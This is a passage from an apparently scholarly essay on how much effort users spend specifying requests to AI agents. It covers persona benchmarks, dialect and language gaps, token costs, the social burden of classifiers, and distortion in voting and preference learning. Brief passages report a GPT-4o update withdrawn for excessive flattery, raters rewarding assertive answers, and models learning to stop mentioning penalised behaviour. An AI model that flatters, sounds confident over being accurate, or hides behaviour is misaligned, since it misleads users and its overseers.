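Li and colleagues measured completion as the share of a task's requirements that the agent met. Across nine models and 3,330 runs, average completion was 0.689 with the original instructions and 0.441 with the personas' requests. Experts did best, at 0.504, followed by practical users at 0.445, young adults at 0.414 and older adults at 0.402.

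The users in this study were simulated. A model's imitation of how a 70-year-old writes may rely heavily on stereotypes, and Li and colleagues warn against applying the differences to real populations. The older personas also had less education than the other groups and lower incomes than the experts and practical users, so age may not explain their scores even within the simulation.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that simulated users can mislead. The study had people in four countries carry out online shopping tasks, such as returning an order, through an agent running on GPT-4o, and compared their results with those of a language model playing the customer. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39% of the time with real Americans. On tasks where it had never succeeded with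 simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with real ones. Older people did not always do worse. Among white speakers of Standard American English, the success rate was 52% for those aged 55 and over and 49% for those under 35. These participants had signed up for paid studies online, so they were probably more at ease with computers than many people their age.

*PersonaCUABench* is more useful for its breakdown of the losses than for its ranking of the groups. Even the experts' requests scored 0.185 below the original instructions, a loss nearly two-thirds as large as the older adults'. Much of the drop therefore came from replacing a test's careful wording with the way people, even knowledgeable ones, phrase requests.

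In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had asked for and still got part of it wrong. One persona wanted a simple dinner made from a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage, which met three of the four requirements, and the persona rated the answer two out of five. Some of these failures may still have begun with the user's wording, since a persona could mention a requirement only loosely. Only 17% of the cases that lost points did so solely because the user had never raised something. The share was 23% for older adults and 6% for experts. In another 11%, the user had asked to see a draft or a review first, and the agent lost points for stopping as requested.

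Li and colleagues also tried two remedies with one model, GPT-6 Astra. In one run they showed it the persona's profile, and in another they made it ask at least one question before acting. Neither remedy restored the lost task completion. With the profile, the older adults' scores on information tasks fell by 0.07.

Unlike *PersonaCUABench*, Anthropic's coding study has real users. A model read the transcript of each session and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as a passing test or saved code. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value, on the same subject,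 in the same month, so experts choosing different work does not fully explain the gap.

Novices were also more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's. Similarly, when Social Security offices closed, the applicants who most needed help dropped out. A novice who abandons a coding session may lose only an afternoon, but she also has less chance to learn how to ask for what she wants next time.

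Anthropic inferred expertise from how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. Because precise directions counted as evidence of expertise, the study can't separate people who understood the problem from people who were good at describing it. A session that went badly could also have made its user look like a novice. Verified success may understate how well beginners did, because people who don't know how to run a test leave less evidence. On the looser measure of at least partial success, novices reached 77% and users at intermediate level or above reached 91% or 92%.

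Experts got more work out of each message, so novices had to ask more often to get the same amount done. A typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, while one from a novice set off five actions and about 600 words. Part of the gap reflects the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic's adjusted estimates are 9% more actions and 13% more output for each step up the five-point expertise scale, or about 40% more actions and 60% more output over four steps.

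In sessions that produced code, users in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for users in other occupations. Knowing how to program helped less than knowing what the program should do, at least among people who had chosen to use a programming agent.

### Language, dialect and disability

An AI system may handle some people's way of speaking badly, even when they know exactly what they want. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of the vernacular were in that age group. Participants reported their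 own race and dialect, so the figures compare groups and don't establish which features of their messages caused the failures. The study also used GPT-4o, which is an old model by now, and newer agents may do better.

African American English has its own consistent grammar. For example, a speaker can leave out "is", as in "she fun". *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models failed to preserve the meaning and tone of text in the dialect. It also covers research in which African American users found AI writing tools alienating, both when the tools failed to recognise the dialect and when they tried to imitate it. A tool that switched to the user's dialect automatically could therefore replace a compliance cost with a psychological one.

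Speakers of other dialects can switch to standard English, but then they have to do the translating. Having the model translate doesn't fully solve the problem. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) cites research in which "translating" a question into standard English within the prompt still left a significant gap in performance. *DialectLLM* (2026) suggests one reason: even models such as Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble identifying which variety of English a user was writing. It also argues that a model that can't do this can't reliably understand the request. That seems too strong, since people often understand a sentence without being able to identify the speaker's dialect.

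The evidence on people outside the United States is mixed. Among participants aged 18 to 34, Seshadri and colleagues recorded success rates of 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, compared with 49.2% for speakers of Standard American English. With about 40 people in each group, these differences were not statistically significant. All the participants described themselves as at least proficient in English, so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle with it. *PersonaCUABench* included a simulated immigrant with a language barrier among its travel personas. That persona's requests scored 0.50, below the travel expert's 0.57 but above the older and younger adults', though one simulated persona is weak evidence.

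A survey can pick up difficulties that a success rate misses. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the problems they had with AI tools. They use "alignment debt" to mean the extra work that falls on users when a system does not fit their circumstances, and they divide it into four categories. Their percentages cover 385 people:

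- Cultural and linguistic debt (51.9%) includes systems that misunderstand a user's accent or language, lack cultural awareness or seem biased or rude.
- Infrastructural debt (43.1%) includes slow answers and the need for a stronger internet connection.
- Epistemic debt (33.8%) includes wrong answers, misinformation and missing sources.
- Interaction debt (14.0%) means that the user struggles to write prompts or be understood.

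Interaction debt, the category closest to specification, was the least common. That may be because the sample was young and well educated: 95% were under 35, and about 85% had gone beyond secondary school. Most used AI every day. People who gave up on chatbots after one try were unlikely to answer a survey for AI users. Respondents may also have been reluctant to admit they found prompting hard. The blind Facebook users who blamed themselves for a badly designed menu might not have reported it as a software fault either.

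All of these figures are self-reported. Respondents ticked problems on a list, which shows how many had met a problem but not how much time it took. Oyemike and colleagues emphasise that all 385 had at least one kind of debt, but this was guaranteed because they had already excluded the 26 people who ticked nothing that counted towards the four categories.

Some of the extra cost of using another language appears on a bill. The software that splits text into tokens usually learned mostly from English, so it breaks other languages into more pieces. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measures the difference on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

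P = tokens for the text in a given language / tokens for the same text in English

If P is 2, the same content uses twice as many tokens. Anyone paying by the token pays double, and the model can take in only half as much at once. P depends on the translation. Two Brazilian Portuguese versions of the declaration gave 1.22 and 1.15 with the same software.

*The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites research from before the current generation of models that found premiums of up to 15 times for some languages. More recent figures are lower but still uneven. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that every other language it tested used more tokens than English. Bengali used 1.56 times as many with GPT-4o but about 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two models that anyone can download. A model that could take in 90 pages of English could take in about 58 pages of Bengali at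 the lower premium and 20 at the higher one. A school in Bangladesh that ran a downloaded model to avoid fees would have less room for its pupils' questions and would need more computing power to answer them.

A low token count can also be misleading. Câmara found that the software for one model, Tucano, replaced up to half of the text in some non-Latin scripts with a single marker for "unknown". This makes the count very low because the model never receives the replaced words.

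Whoever buys tokens directly, such as a small company building an app in Bengali, mostly pays the token premium first. The company may pass it on to users by raising prices or shortening conversations. Someone with a flat monthly subscription may never see the premium, but she could reach her usage limit sooner than an English speaker would.

For disabled people, an empty text box removes some work and adds some. A blind user does not have to search a chat for a "report" button the way Hosamane and colleagues' participants had to search Facebook. But if a permission prompt opens without moving the screen reader to it, she has to search for the prompt. Corrections also take longer for people who find typing difficult. A 20-word correction takes 30 seconds at 40 words a minute and four minutes at five words a minute. If a quarter of each person's messages are corrections, the slower typist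 spends much more time on them, even though the system misunderstands both people equally often.

### Measuring what it costs to get through

A success rate measures whether people got what they asked for, but not how hard they had to work for it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines a measure of that effort for a related problem. An institution uses a classifier, a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and people can change the information the classifier uses. Lenders use credit scores this way, and even creditworthy Americans open extra credit lines to improve theirs.

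Let x be what a person presents to the classifier f, with f(x) = 1 if it accepts her. She can present x′ instead, at a cost of c(x, x′). Let y = 1 if she is in fact qualified. The social burden of the classifier is

B₊(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1 ]

The measure is the lowest cost at which each qualified person could change enough to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. A person's cost is zero if the classifier would accept her as she is.

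Milli and colleagues assume that it takes more effort to look more qualified and none to look less so. Under that assumption, any classifier works like a threshold on the probability that a person is qualified, given what she presents. If nobody changed what they present, the most accurate threshold would be 50%. But unqualified people can also make themselves look more qualified, so the institution can often become more accurate by raising the threshold. Milli and colleagues prove that gaining accuracy this way always increases the social burden.

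Suppose an AI company lets its model give detailed answers about drug overdoses only to people who are probably health workers, and uses a classifier to estimate this from how they write. Two groups of nurses are equally qualified, but group A writes the kind of English the classifier was trained on, and group B writes English as a second language. The classifier initially gives half of group A a 60% probability of being health workers and the other half 40%. In group B, half start at 50% and half at 30%. Raising the estimate by ten percentage points takes a nurse in group A one minute of rewriting and a nurse in group B two.

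| | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 minutes | (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 minute |
| Group B | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 minutes | (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 minutes |

The stricter threshold doubles the burden for both groups and widens the gap between them from 1.5 minutes to 3. In Milli and colleagues' model, the burden can likewise fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the difference grows as the institution becomes more accurate.

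This trade-off exists because the company is trying to keep some people out, which it isn't doing with most requests to an AI system. If "accepted" means "correctly understood", the same formula gives the least effort a person needs to get the right result, and a company can reduce that effort without letting in anyone it wanted to exclude. A model that handled second-language English as well as standard English would save group B time without reducing accuracy.

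The measure also counts people who give up, because it uses the work they would have had to do to get an answer. Suppose no nurse will spend more than five minutes rewriting a question. At the 50% threshold, everybody in group B gets an answer, after an average of two minutes' work. At 60%, half of them would need six minutes, so they give up, and the other half get an answer after two minutes each. A company that averaged only the time spent by group B nurses who got an answer would find two minutes in both cases.

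## How the effort of explaining changes what people say

A nurse who rewrites her question until a classifier accepts it spends extra time and ends up sending a different question. The effort that makes some people give up can change what others say in at least four ways.

| Mechanism | What the person starts with | What reaches the system | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A need that seems tiring, risky or pointless to mention | A shorter request that looks complete | Users do leave needs out, but their reasons are mostly guesswork |
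| Substitution | A liking she can't fully explain | Whatever part of it is easy to put into words | Inferred from experiments with jam and posters |
| Fitting the form | A situation with its own particulars | The nearest category on offer | Inferred from law and public benefits |
| Rater shortcuts | An answer that is slow or hard to judge | A mark for how confident or agreeable it sounds | Direct |

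### Leaving things out

In 2011 the philosopher Kristie Dotson described a severe form of omission, which she called "testimonial smothering". According to the definition quoted in her interview with The Feminist Wire, a speaker cuts her testimony down to what her audience has shown it can understand. Dotson sets three conditions for smothering: the withheld testimony is risky to give, the audience has shown that it can't understand it, and this failure comes from "pernicious ignorance", a persistent gap in the audience's knowledge that harms the speaker. She distinguishes smothering from "testimonial quieting", in which the audience fails to recognise the speaker as someone who knows anything.

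Ordinary brevity leaves out what the listener can fill in or doesn't need. A woman who asks for a flight to Lisbon doesn't add that Lisbon is in Portugal. Smothering leaves out things the listener needs and can't fill in. A patient might describe her rash to a doctor but not her pain, because he dismissed it last time. She would have told a better listener about the pain, and the doctor has no sign that anything is missing.

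Dotson's term would be too strong for the Booking.com users who at first typed only "Myrtle Beach", because they risked nothing by mentioning their dog. Someone who has watched an assistant mangle her dialect, and who now tells it as little as possible about her health, would fit much better. Chat logs can't show how many such people there are, because a message that someone decided not to write leaves no trace. Researchers would have to ask people afterwards what they had wanted to say, or give them the same task with a listener they trust. (Models can also learn to stop mentioning behaviour that their training penalises.)

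Short messages are easy to misread, too. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, expresses the problem as

P(B | M, C) ≠ P(B | M)

where B is what someone does, M is what she knows and wants, and C is her circumstances, such as how tired she is, how much time she has and how well she writes the language. The slides imagine an AI assistant that learns from academics' reviews of each other's papers. A professor with little teaching writes 800 words per review, and a postdoc who works 60 hours a week writes 400 at midnight. If the designers take length as a sign of care, they will collect more examples from the professor. The assistant then suits the professor better, so he uses it more and supplies still more examples.

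In the slides' illustration, a 10% advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds. This growth depends on the assistant's quality rising more than in proportion to the data. Suppose each round raises the ratio between the two users' quality of help to the power p. A p of about 1.09 turns the 10% advantage into 40%, but a p of 0.9 shrinks it to 2%. Extra data often helps less and less, so the gap could close by itself. In the meantime, the postdoc would still get worse help for reasons unrelated to what she wanted.

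### Saying what is easy to say

Asking people why they like something can change what they like. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The students tasted five jams of varying quality, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their degree. The ratings of those who wrote about their degree had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams. In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion, measured by the ratings of students who had evaluated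 the courses.

But an expert can't tell a student which jam she enjoys, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let people judge their own choices in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, believing that nobody would read their answers. The other group wrote about their studies and career plans. All the women then rated the posters. Afterward, the experimenter unexpectedly offered each woman a poster to take home and left the room while she chose.

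Of the women who had not given reasons, 20 of 21 (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) of those who had. About 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of them by phone and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons scored about half a standard deviation lower on these questions combined. On the day they chose, they had liked their posters at least as much as the other group liked theirs, so asking about satisfaction then would have missed the problem.

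Wilson and colleagues think people often can't tell why they like a painting, so they come up with reasons that sound plausible and are easy to say. They then adopt the opinion those reasons imply, until the reasons fade and the old opinion returns. The women's notes fit this explanation. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), although the other group didn't much like those posters. Their ratings closely followed what they wrote. Ratings also changed mostly among women who had taken few art courses, probably because people who know a subject give reasons that better match what they already think.

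The later regret is harder to explain. If it came from picking the wrong poster, the women who gave reasons but still took an art poster should have been as happy as those who took one without giving reasons, but they were somewhat less happy. The groups are too small to settle this, since only six women who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster answered the phone.

The jam study also has weaknesses. The MIT Press Reader notes that students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected someone to check. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they could have mixed up the flavours. In an early version, five students explained each jam straight after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to prove much.

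Later experiments suggest the effect depends on the task. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, showed 153 students 15 facts about each of four flats. Some students then spent four minutes listing reasons for and against each flat, but their ratings were much like everyone else's. Thorsteinson and Withrow suggest this was because the students only read about the flats. Someone who visits a flat also forms impressions she can't easily describe, and listing reasons may push those aside. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons made people's judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one.

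Giving reasons may also make people less consistent. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, asked 60 students to rate the same jellybean flavours twice, about 40 minutes apart. On a 50-point scale, ratings shifted by an average of 4.7 points among students who had to think hard about each flavour, compared with 3.4 among students who got no instructions. But the samples were small, and a related finding of Dijksterhuis's, that people choose better after a distraction than after thinking, did not replicate in an experiment with almost 400 people.

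None of these people were instructing a machine, so applying the findings to AI systems is an inference. If the pattern carries over, asking for reasons should do little harm when a traveller compares fares and connection times, because she can already name what she is comparing. It is riskier when she looks at photographs of hotels or judges the tone of a letter. Suppose she rejects a hotel because the lobby looks gloomy, but when the agent asks why, she says the hotel is far from the centre, which is also true and easier to say. The agent then suggests five hotels that are central but have gloomy lobbies. She could give a friend the same misleading reason, but the friend might see from her expression that she dislikes the next photograph.

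Writing things down can also help. In a second experiment by Thorsteinson and Withrow, students chose between four imaginary cars after reading 48 facts about them. Of those who took notes and then thought it over, 71% chose the car with the most good features, compared with 49% of those who thought it over without notes. The notes recorded facts about the cars, whereas the women with the posters had to explain their own feelings.

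### Fitting the form

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A person in danger for any other reason has to present the danger as arising from one of these.

Fauziya Kassindja left Togo in 1994, aged 17, to escape a forced marriage and the genital cutting that was to come with it. The Refugee Convention does not list sex as a ground for protection. In *Matter of Kasinga* (1996), the US Board of Immigration Appeals granted her asylum as a member of a social group, defined as young women of her tribe who had not undergone cutting as the tribe practised it and who opposed the practice. The definition leaves out her father's death, which had left her without a protector. It includes her opposition to cutting, which gave a young woman fleeing her relatives something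 like a political position.

The category helped her, and later applicants could build on it. She also had lawyers who knew how to argue for it. An applicant without a lawyer might tell the same story in her own words and lose because she never connected it to one of the five grounds. One successful case can't show how often that happens, or how often applicants leave out something important to make their story fit.

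AI systems also use forms, including drop-down menus, preference profiles and thumbs-up buttons. A rater who thinks both itineraries are bad still has to pick one if the screen offers only two buttons. When a developer combines many people's choices, these limits cause a loss that mathematicians can calculate.

An empty text box lets the user write anything, but the airline's system still has fixed categories, and the agent chooses among them out of the user's sight. If the woman had described exactly what her father could manage, the agent might have ticked "wheelchair" or ticked nothing, and she would have found out at the airport. On a paper form, she would at least have seen that neither box was right and could have phoned the airline.

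### Judging by what is quick to see

Raters can also save effort by judging how confident an answer sounds instead of checking it. Checking a medical answer properly might take half an hour, while noticing its tone takes a few seconds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects scores. The researchers generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to score them and point out errors. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also skewed their judgment of how many errors an answer contained. Their overall scores reflected many kinds of mistake but gave too little weight to false statements and inconsistency. The study also found preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes a model more assertive.

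The formula that developers use to turn choices into scores can't separate the two influences. Suppose that raters respond to an answer's quality U and also to how confident it sounds, S, with a weight of γ:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[(U(A) − U(B)) + γ(S(A) − S(B))]))

Suppose answer A is one point better, answer B sounds two points more confident, and β and γ both equal 1. Raters will then pick the better answer only 27% of the time, and a developer who sees only their choices will conclude that B is better by one point. Adding raters would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the combined score more precise. The developer would need to compare answers that sound equally confident, or pay someone to check the facts.

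Visible effort can earn credit in the same way. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025) asked people to rate short descriptions of how someone reasons. They rated careful reasoners above quick ones even when both were described as equally accurate (95% in one version). Language models also preferred the careful reasoners. The people were rating imaginary reasoners, not AI answers, and slow thinking may deserve some credit that an accuracy score misses. But if the preference carries over to AI answers, a model could earn better ratings by appearing to have worked hard, and replacing human raters with language models would not necessarily prevent this.

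In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said can favour agreeable responses. Like the women who were happy with their posters on the day they chose them, users can tell at once that an answer is pleasant to read, but they may need weeks to find out whether the advice was any good.

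These findings support the claim that raters reward confidence and agreeableness, but they give weaker support to the claim that difficulty causes this. To test the second claim, researchers would have to vary how hard the answers are to judge, or how much time raters have, and see whether raters reward confidence more when judging takes more work.

### Whether there was a message to distort

Many psychologists doubt that people already have a preference in mind for the effort of explaining to distort, though the discussion so far seems to assume they do. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people's preferences depended on whether they were asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. In a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people were keener on a medical treatment when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although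 the figures were equivalent. *Constructive Alignment* concludes that asking about a preference influences how it forms.

People may even come up with their reasons after they choose. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people picked their favourite jam and the experimenters secretly switched it. Some of the tasters then explained why they had chosen a jam they had turned down. If people work out their preferences as they go, the women who wrote about the posters may have formed a different preference from the others, and it is unclear why that preference should be considered worse.

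The best reply to this objection is that people build preferences from reasons and values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold this view, while agreeing that preferences are not basic. A person may have no ranking of two flights until she sees them and still care about sparing her father pain. A ranking that ignores that concern is a bad one by her own standards, even if she had no earlier ranking for it to contradict. Her father's difficulty with stairs is also a fact that does not depend on how anyone asks about it. So the objection is a weak excuse for omissions, or for marks that reward a confident falsehood.

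This objection has more force against the experiments on reasons. Their best evidence of distortion is that people who had explained their reasons were less satisfied with their choice weeks later. Treating this as distortion assumes that the later opinion should count for more than the earlier one. That seems reasonable for a poster on a bedroom wall, but less so for someone who thinks hard about a prejudice, gives it up and then slides back into it. Wilson and colleagues say that examining one's reasons may be worthwhile in such cases.

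Sometimes a person's values don't settle which option they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people may have no common scale for two things they care about, such as an afternoon with an old friend and a day's rest before a wedding. Two ways of asking could then produce different answers, neither of them false. Whoever designs the question has some power over the answer, and the user is unlikely to notice. This is why *Constructive Alignment* holds that a high rate of satisfied preferences proves little, since a system could achieve it by respecting what people want or by changing it.

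*Constructive Alignment* proposes judging systems partly by whether people would endorse, on reflection, the way their preferences are changing. But reflecting usually involves giving reasons, and giving reasons led some women to take home the cat poster. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold a general-purpose assistant to the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to agree on. A good travel agent asks whether everyone in the party can manage the connection, even if the customer has not yet formed a preference about it. If the assistant did the same, the woman would have to supply only a fact about her father. The people who write the standards would have to think of the question first, and they would need someone like her father to tell them that it matters.

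## How much is lost when preferences become votes and comparisons

Agreeing on standards for a good assistant and training a model on human feedback both require combining what many people want. This is easiest when each person gives a short response, such as a vote or a click on the better of two answers. But these record only which option a person prefers, not how strongly. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, have calculated how much worse a group's decisions can be without that information.

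Suppose a travel agent needs one default for 100 customers. Option A is to book the cheapest connection, and option B is to avoid long walks between flights. Each customer has one point to divide between the options according to how much she values them. Fifty-one customers hardly mind, so they value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49. The other 49 travel with someone who can't walk far, and they value A at 0 and B at 1. If each customer sends a single bit, a vote for A or B, A wins by 51 to 49. The total values are:

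A: 51 × 0.51 + 49 × 0 = 26.01

B: 51 × 0.49 + 49 × 1 = 73.99

A wins the vote 51 to 49, but B is worth about 2.8 times as much in total. With A, the 51 voters who prefer it gain 0.02 points each, or about one point in total, while the other 49 lose a whole point each. The loss falls on the people with intense preferences because their votes count no more than those of people who barely care.

This figure of 2.8 is a distortion ratio, the welfare of the best option divided by the welfare of the option chosen from limited information. A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, credit the idea to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein. The distortion of a voting rule f is its ratio in the worst case:

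distortion(f) = the largest possible value of [ W(best option) / W(option that f picks) ]

W is the sum of everyone's values for an option, and the worst case covers every set of values that fits the votes.

A different way of counting the votes would not solve the problem. The same 51 to 49 result could come from 51 people who care only about A and 49 who slightly prefer B. A would then be worth 75.01 and B 24.99. Anyone who saw only the votes could not tell the two situations apart. Anshelevich and colleagues show that the ratio can reach 3 when the vote is evenly split.

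A slightly longer answer would help. If the customers rounded their values to the nearest half point, the 51 would report 0.5 for each option, and B would win by 74.5 to 25.5. But if enough of the 51 exaggerated by giving A the whole point, A would win again.

### What a longer answer buys

More options make the possible loss much larger. Suppose n people each divide one point among m options and then vote for their favourite. The winner must be the favourite of at least n/m people, each of whom must value it at 1/m or more, so its total value is at least n/m². No option can be worth more than n, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 with ten options. Asking people to rank all the options takes more of their time but hardly improves this guarantee. Anshelevich and colleagues report that, for any rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance, the worst case still grows in proportion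 to m². Rules that pick the winner by lottery do better. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues designed one in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2024) whose distortion grows only with the square root of m, the slowest growth possible for such a rule.

Designers can also change the question. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, studied how the number of bits that each voter sends affects distortion. One bit is enough for a yes or no, and three bits are enough to pick one of eight answers. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, then worked out how many bits each person must send to keep the distortion down to a target d:

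- about m/d bits if the organiser fixes the question in advance (a deterministic rule)
- about m/d³ bits if the organiser draws the question at random and puts it to everyone (a randomised rule)

Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the burden grows and not how many bits a real vote would take. With 1,000 options, they give:

| Target distortion | Fixed question | Random question |
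|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 125 |
| 5 | 200 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |

An organiser who accepts twice the loss can ask voters for half as much information if the question is fixed, or an eighth as much if it is random.

Only the method with the fixed question clearly saves people effort. Each person names several favourites and says roughly how much she values each. This can keep the distortion below a constant, however many options there are, while using slightly fewer bits than a full ranking. So it is better to ask people roughly how much they like their favourites than to have them rank the rest.

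The random question shortens the voter's message without reducing her effort. She must first value every option to the nearest 1/(128m³), which is one part in 128,000 with ten options. She then compresses these values using random functions published by the organiser and sends the result. The organiser adds up the voters' results to estimate which options have the highest totals. Software could do the compression, but the voter would still have to come up with the values. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, treats communication as a proxy for mental effort but admits that a voter may have to work out her full ranking before she can send even a short message. He also doubts that people can put numbers on how they feel about political candidates.

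One compromise is to ask people to rank the options and then answer a few questions about how strong their preferences are. Anshelevich and colleagues describe research in which one such question per person reduced the worst-case loss from the order of m² to the order of m, where m is the number of options. With ten options, each voter would do one more small task, and the worst-case loss would fall roughly tenfold.

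### Voting in a few rounds

People can also answer in stages, so that they consider only the options still in contention. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) studies how many stages this takes, using a different measure called metric distortion. This measure treats voters and options as points in space, and a voter is worse off the farther she is from the winner. Distortion is the ratio of the voters' total distance from the winner to their total distance from the best option. Distances restrict how much preferences can vary, so the guarantees are far better. The best deterministic rules achieve a distortion of 3 with any number of options.

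One of these rules, Plurality Veto, needs only a favourite and a veto from each voter. Every option starts with one point for each person who likes it best. Voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the last option with any points wins. But 1,000 voters have to wait for one another through about 1,000 turns.

The new method, which Chen, Cheng and Wang published in October 2026, works more like a knockout tournament. In the first round, everyone names a favourite, and people with the same favourite form a group. The groups then join into larger ones, and at each stage the people in a larger group rank only the winners of the smaller groups within it. With r rounds, the distortion is at most 2r − 1. If there are 81 options and each is somebody's favourite, their formula gives:

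| Rounds | What each person does | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Names a favourite, then ranks all 81 | 3 |
| 3 | Names a favourite, then ranks up to 9 options, twice | 5 |
| 5 | Names a favourite, then ranks up to 3 options, four times | 9 |

Ranking three options is much easier than ranking 81, but people have to come back more often, and the guarantee gets weaker. The proof also assumes that everyone answers in every round, but busy people would probably drop out first, as they do when a benefits office asks for another form.

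An organiser who is willing to choose at random needs much less communication from voters. Picking one voter at random and adopting her favourite has an expected metric distortion below 3, and only that voter has to answer. Kempe notes that organisations are rarely willing to make important decisions this way.

### Comparisons as training data

Developers who train models on pairwise comparisons also have to combine many people's brief judgments. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much welfare this can lose. In its model, each person values every possible answer between 0 and 1, and values can differ freely between people. A model based on distances would instead imply that if two people like the same answer and one of them also likes a second, the other must like the second as well. The developer draws people at random and asks each for one comparison.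 The chance that a person picks answer X over answer Y, P(X over Y), follows the formula developers use in training, except that each person has her own values u. If someone comparing an answer worth 1 to her with an answer worth 0 picks the wrong one 1% of the time, then β, the reliability of her choices, is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.60.

These slips help measure how much people care, because people who barely care make more of them. With β at 4.60, the 51 travellers who slightly prefer A would choose it only 52% of the time, while the 49 who need B would almost always choose B. A would get about 27 votes out of 100, so B would win. If people never slipped, their choices would again give no information about how much they cared.

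But the noise in people's choices is an imperfect measure of how strong their preferences are. A person has a 61% chance of choosing an answer worth 0.1 more to her than the alternative, and a difference ten times as large raises that chance only to 99%. Weak preferences therefore have too much influence.

Suppose that 19 people in 100 value one unusual answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81 value the unusual answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The unusual answer is worth 19 points in total, and each of the others is worth 8.1. Yet every answer, including the unusual one, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so the results would look like coin tosses to a developer. With many possible answers, she would probably choose one worth less than half as much as the best, and the 19 people with the strong preference would lose most.

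Gölz and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

if each person gives only one comparison and there are many possible answers. At β = 4.60 this is about 2.34, and for large β it is roughly β/2. Collecting more comparisons in the same way would not help, because the limit holds even with an infinite number of them.

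One method achieves this limit. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) treats training as a game between two models, each trying to produce the answer that people would prefer. It looks for a model that no permitted rival can beat on average. The proof of its guarantee is short. Let ℓ be the average slope of the choice curve between a difference in value of 0 and a difference of 1, with β factored out. The curve is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4 on the same scale. For any two answers, this gives

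P(X over Y) − 1/2 ≤ β(u(X)/4 − ℓu(Y))

Let X come from the NLHF model and Y from the best permitted model. The NLHF model at least ties with every rival, so the left-hand side averages at least zero. Therefore ℓW(best) ≤ W(NLHF)/4, and the ratio W(best)/W(NLHF) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the limit above.

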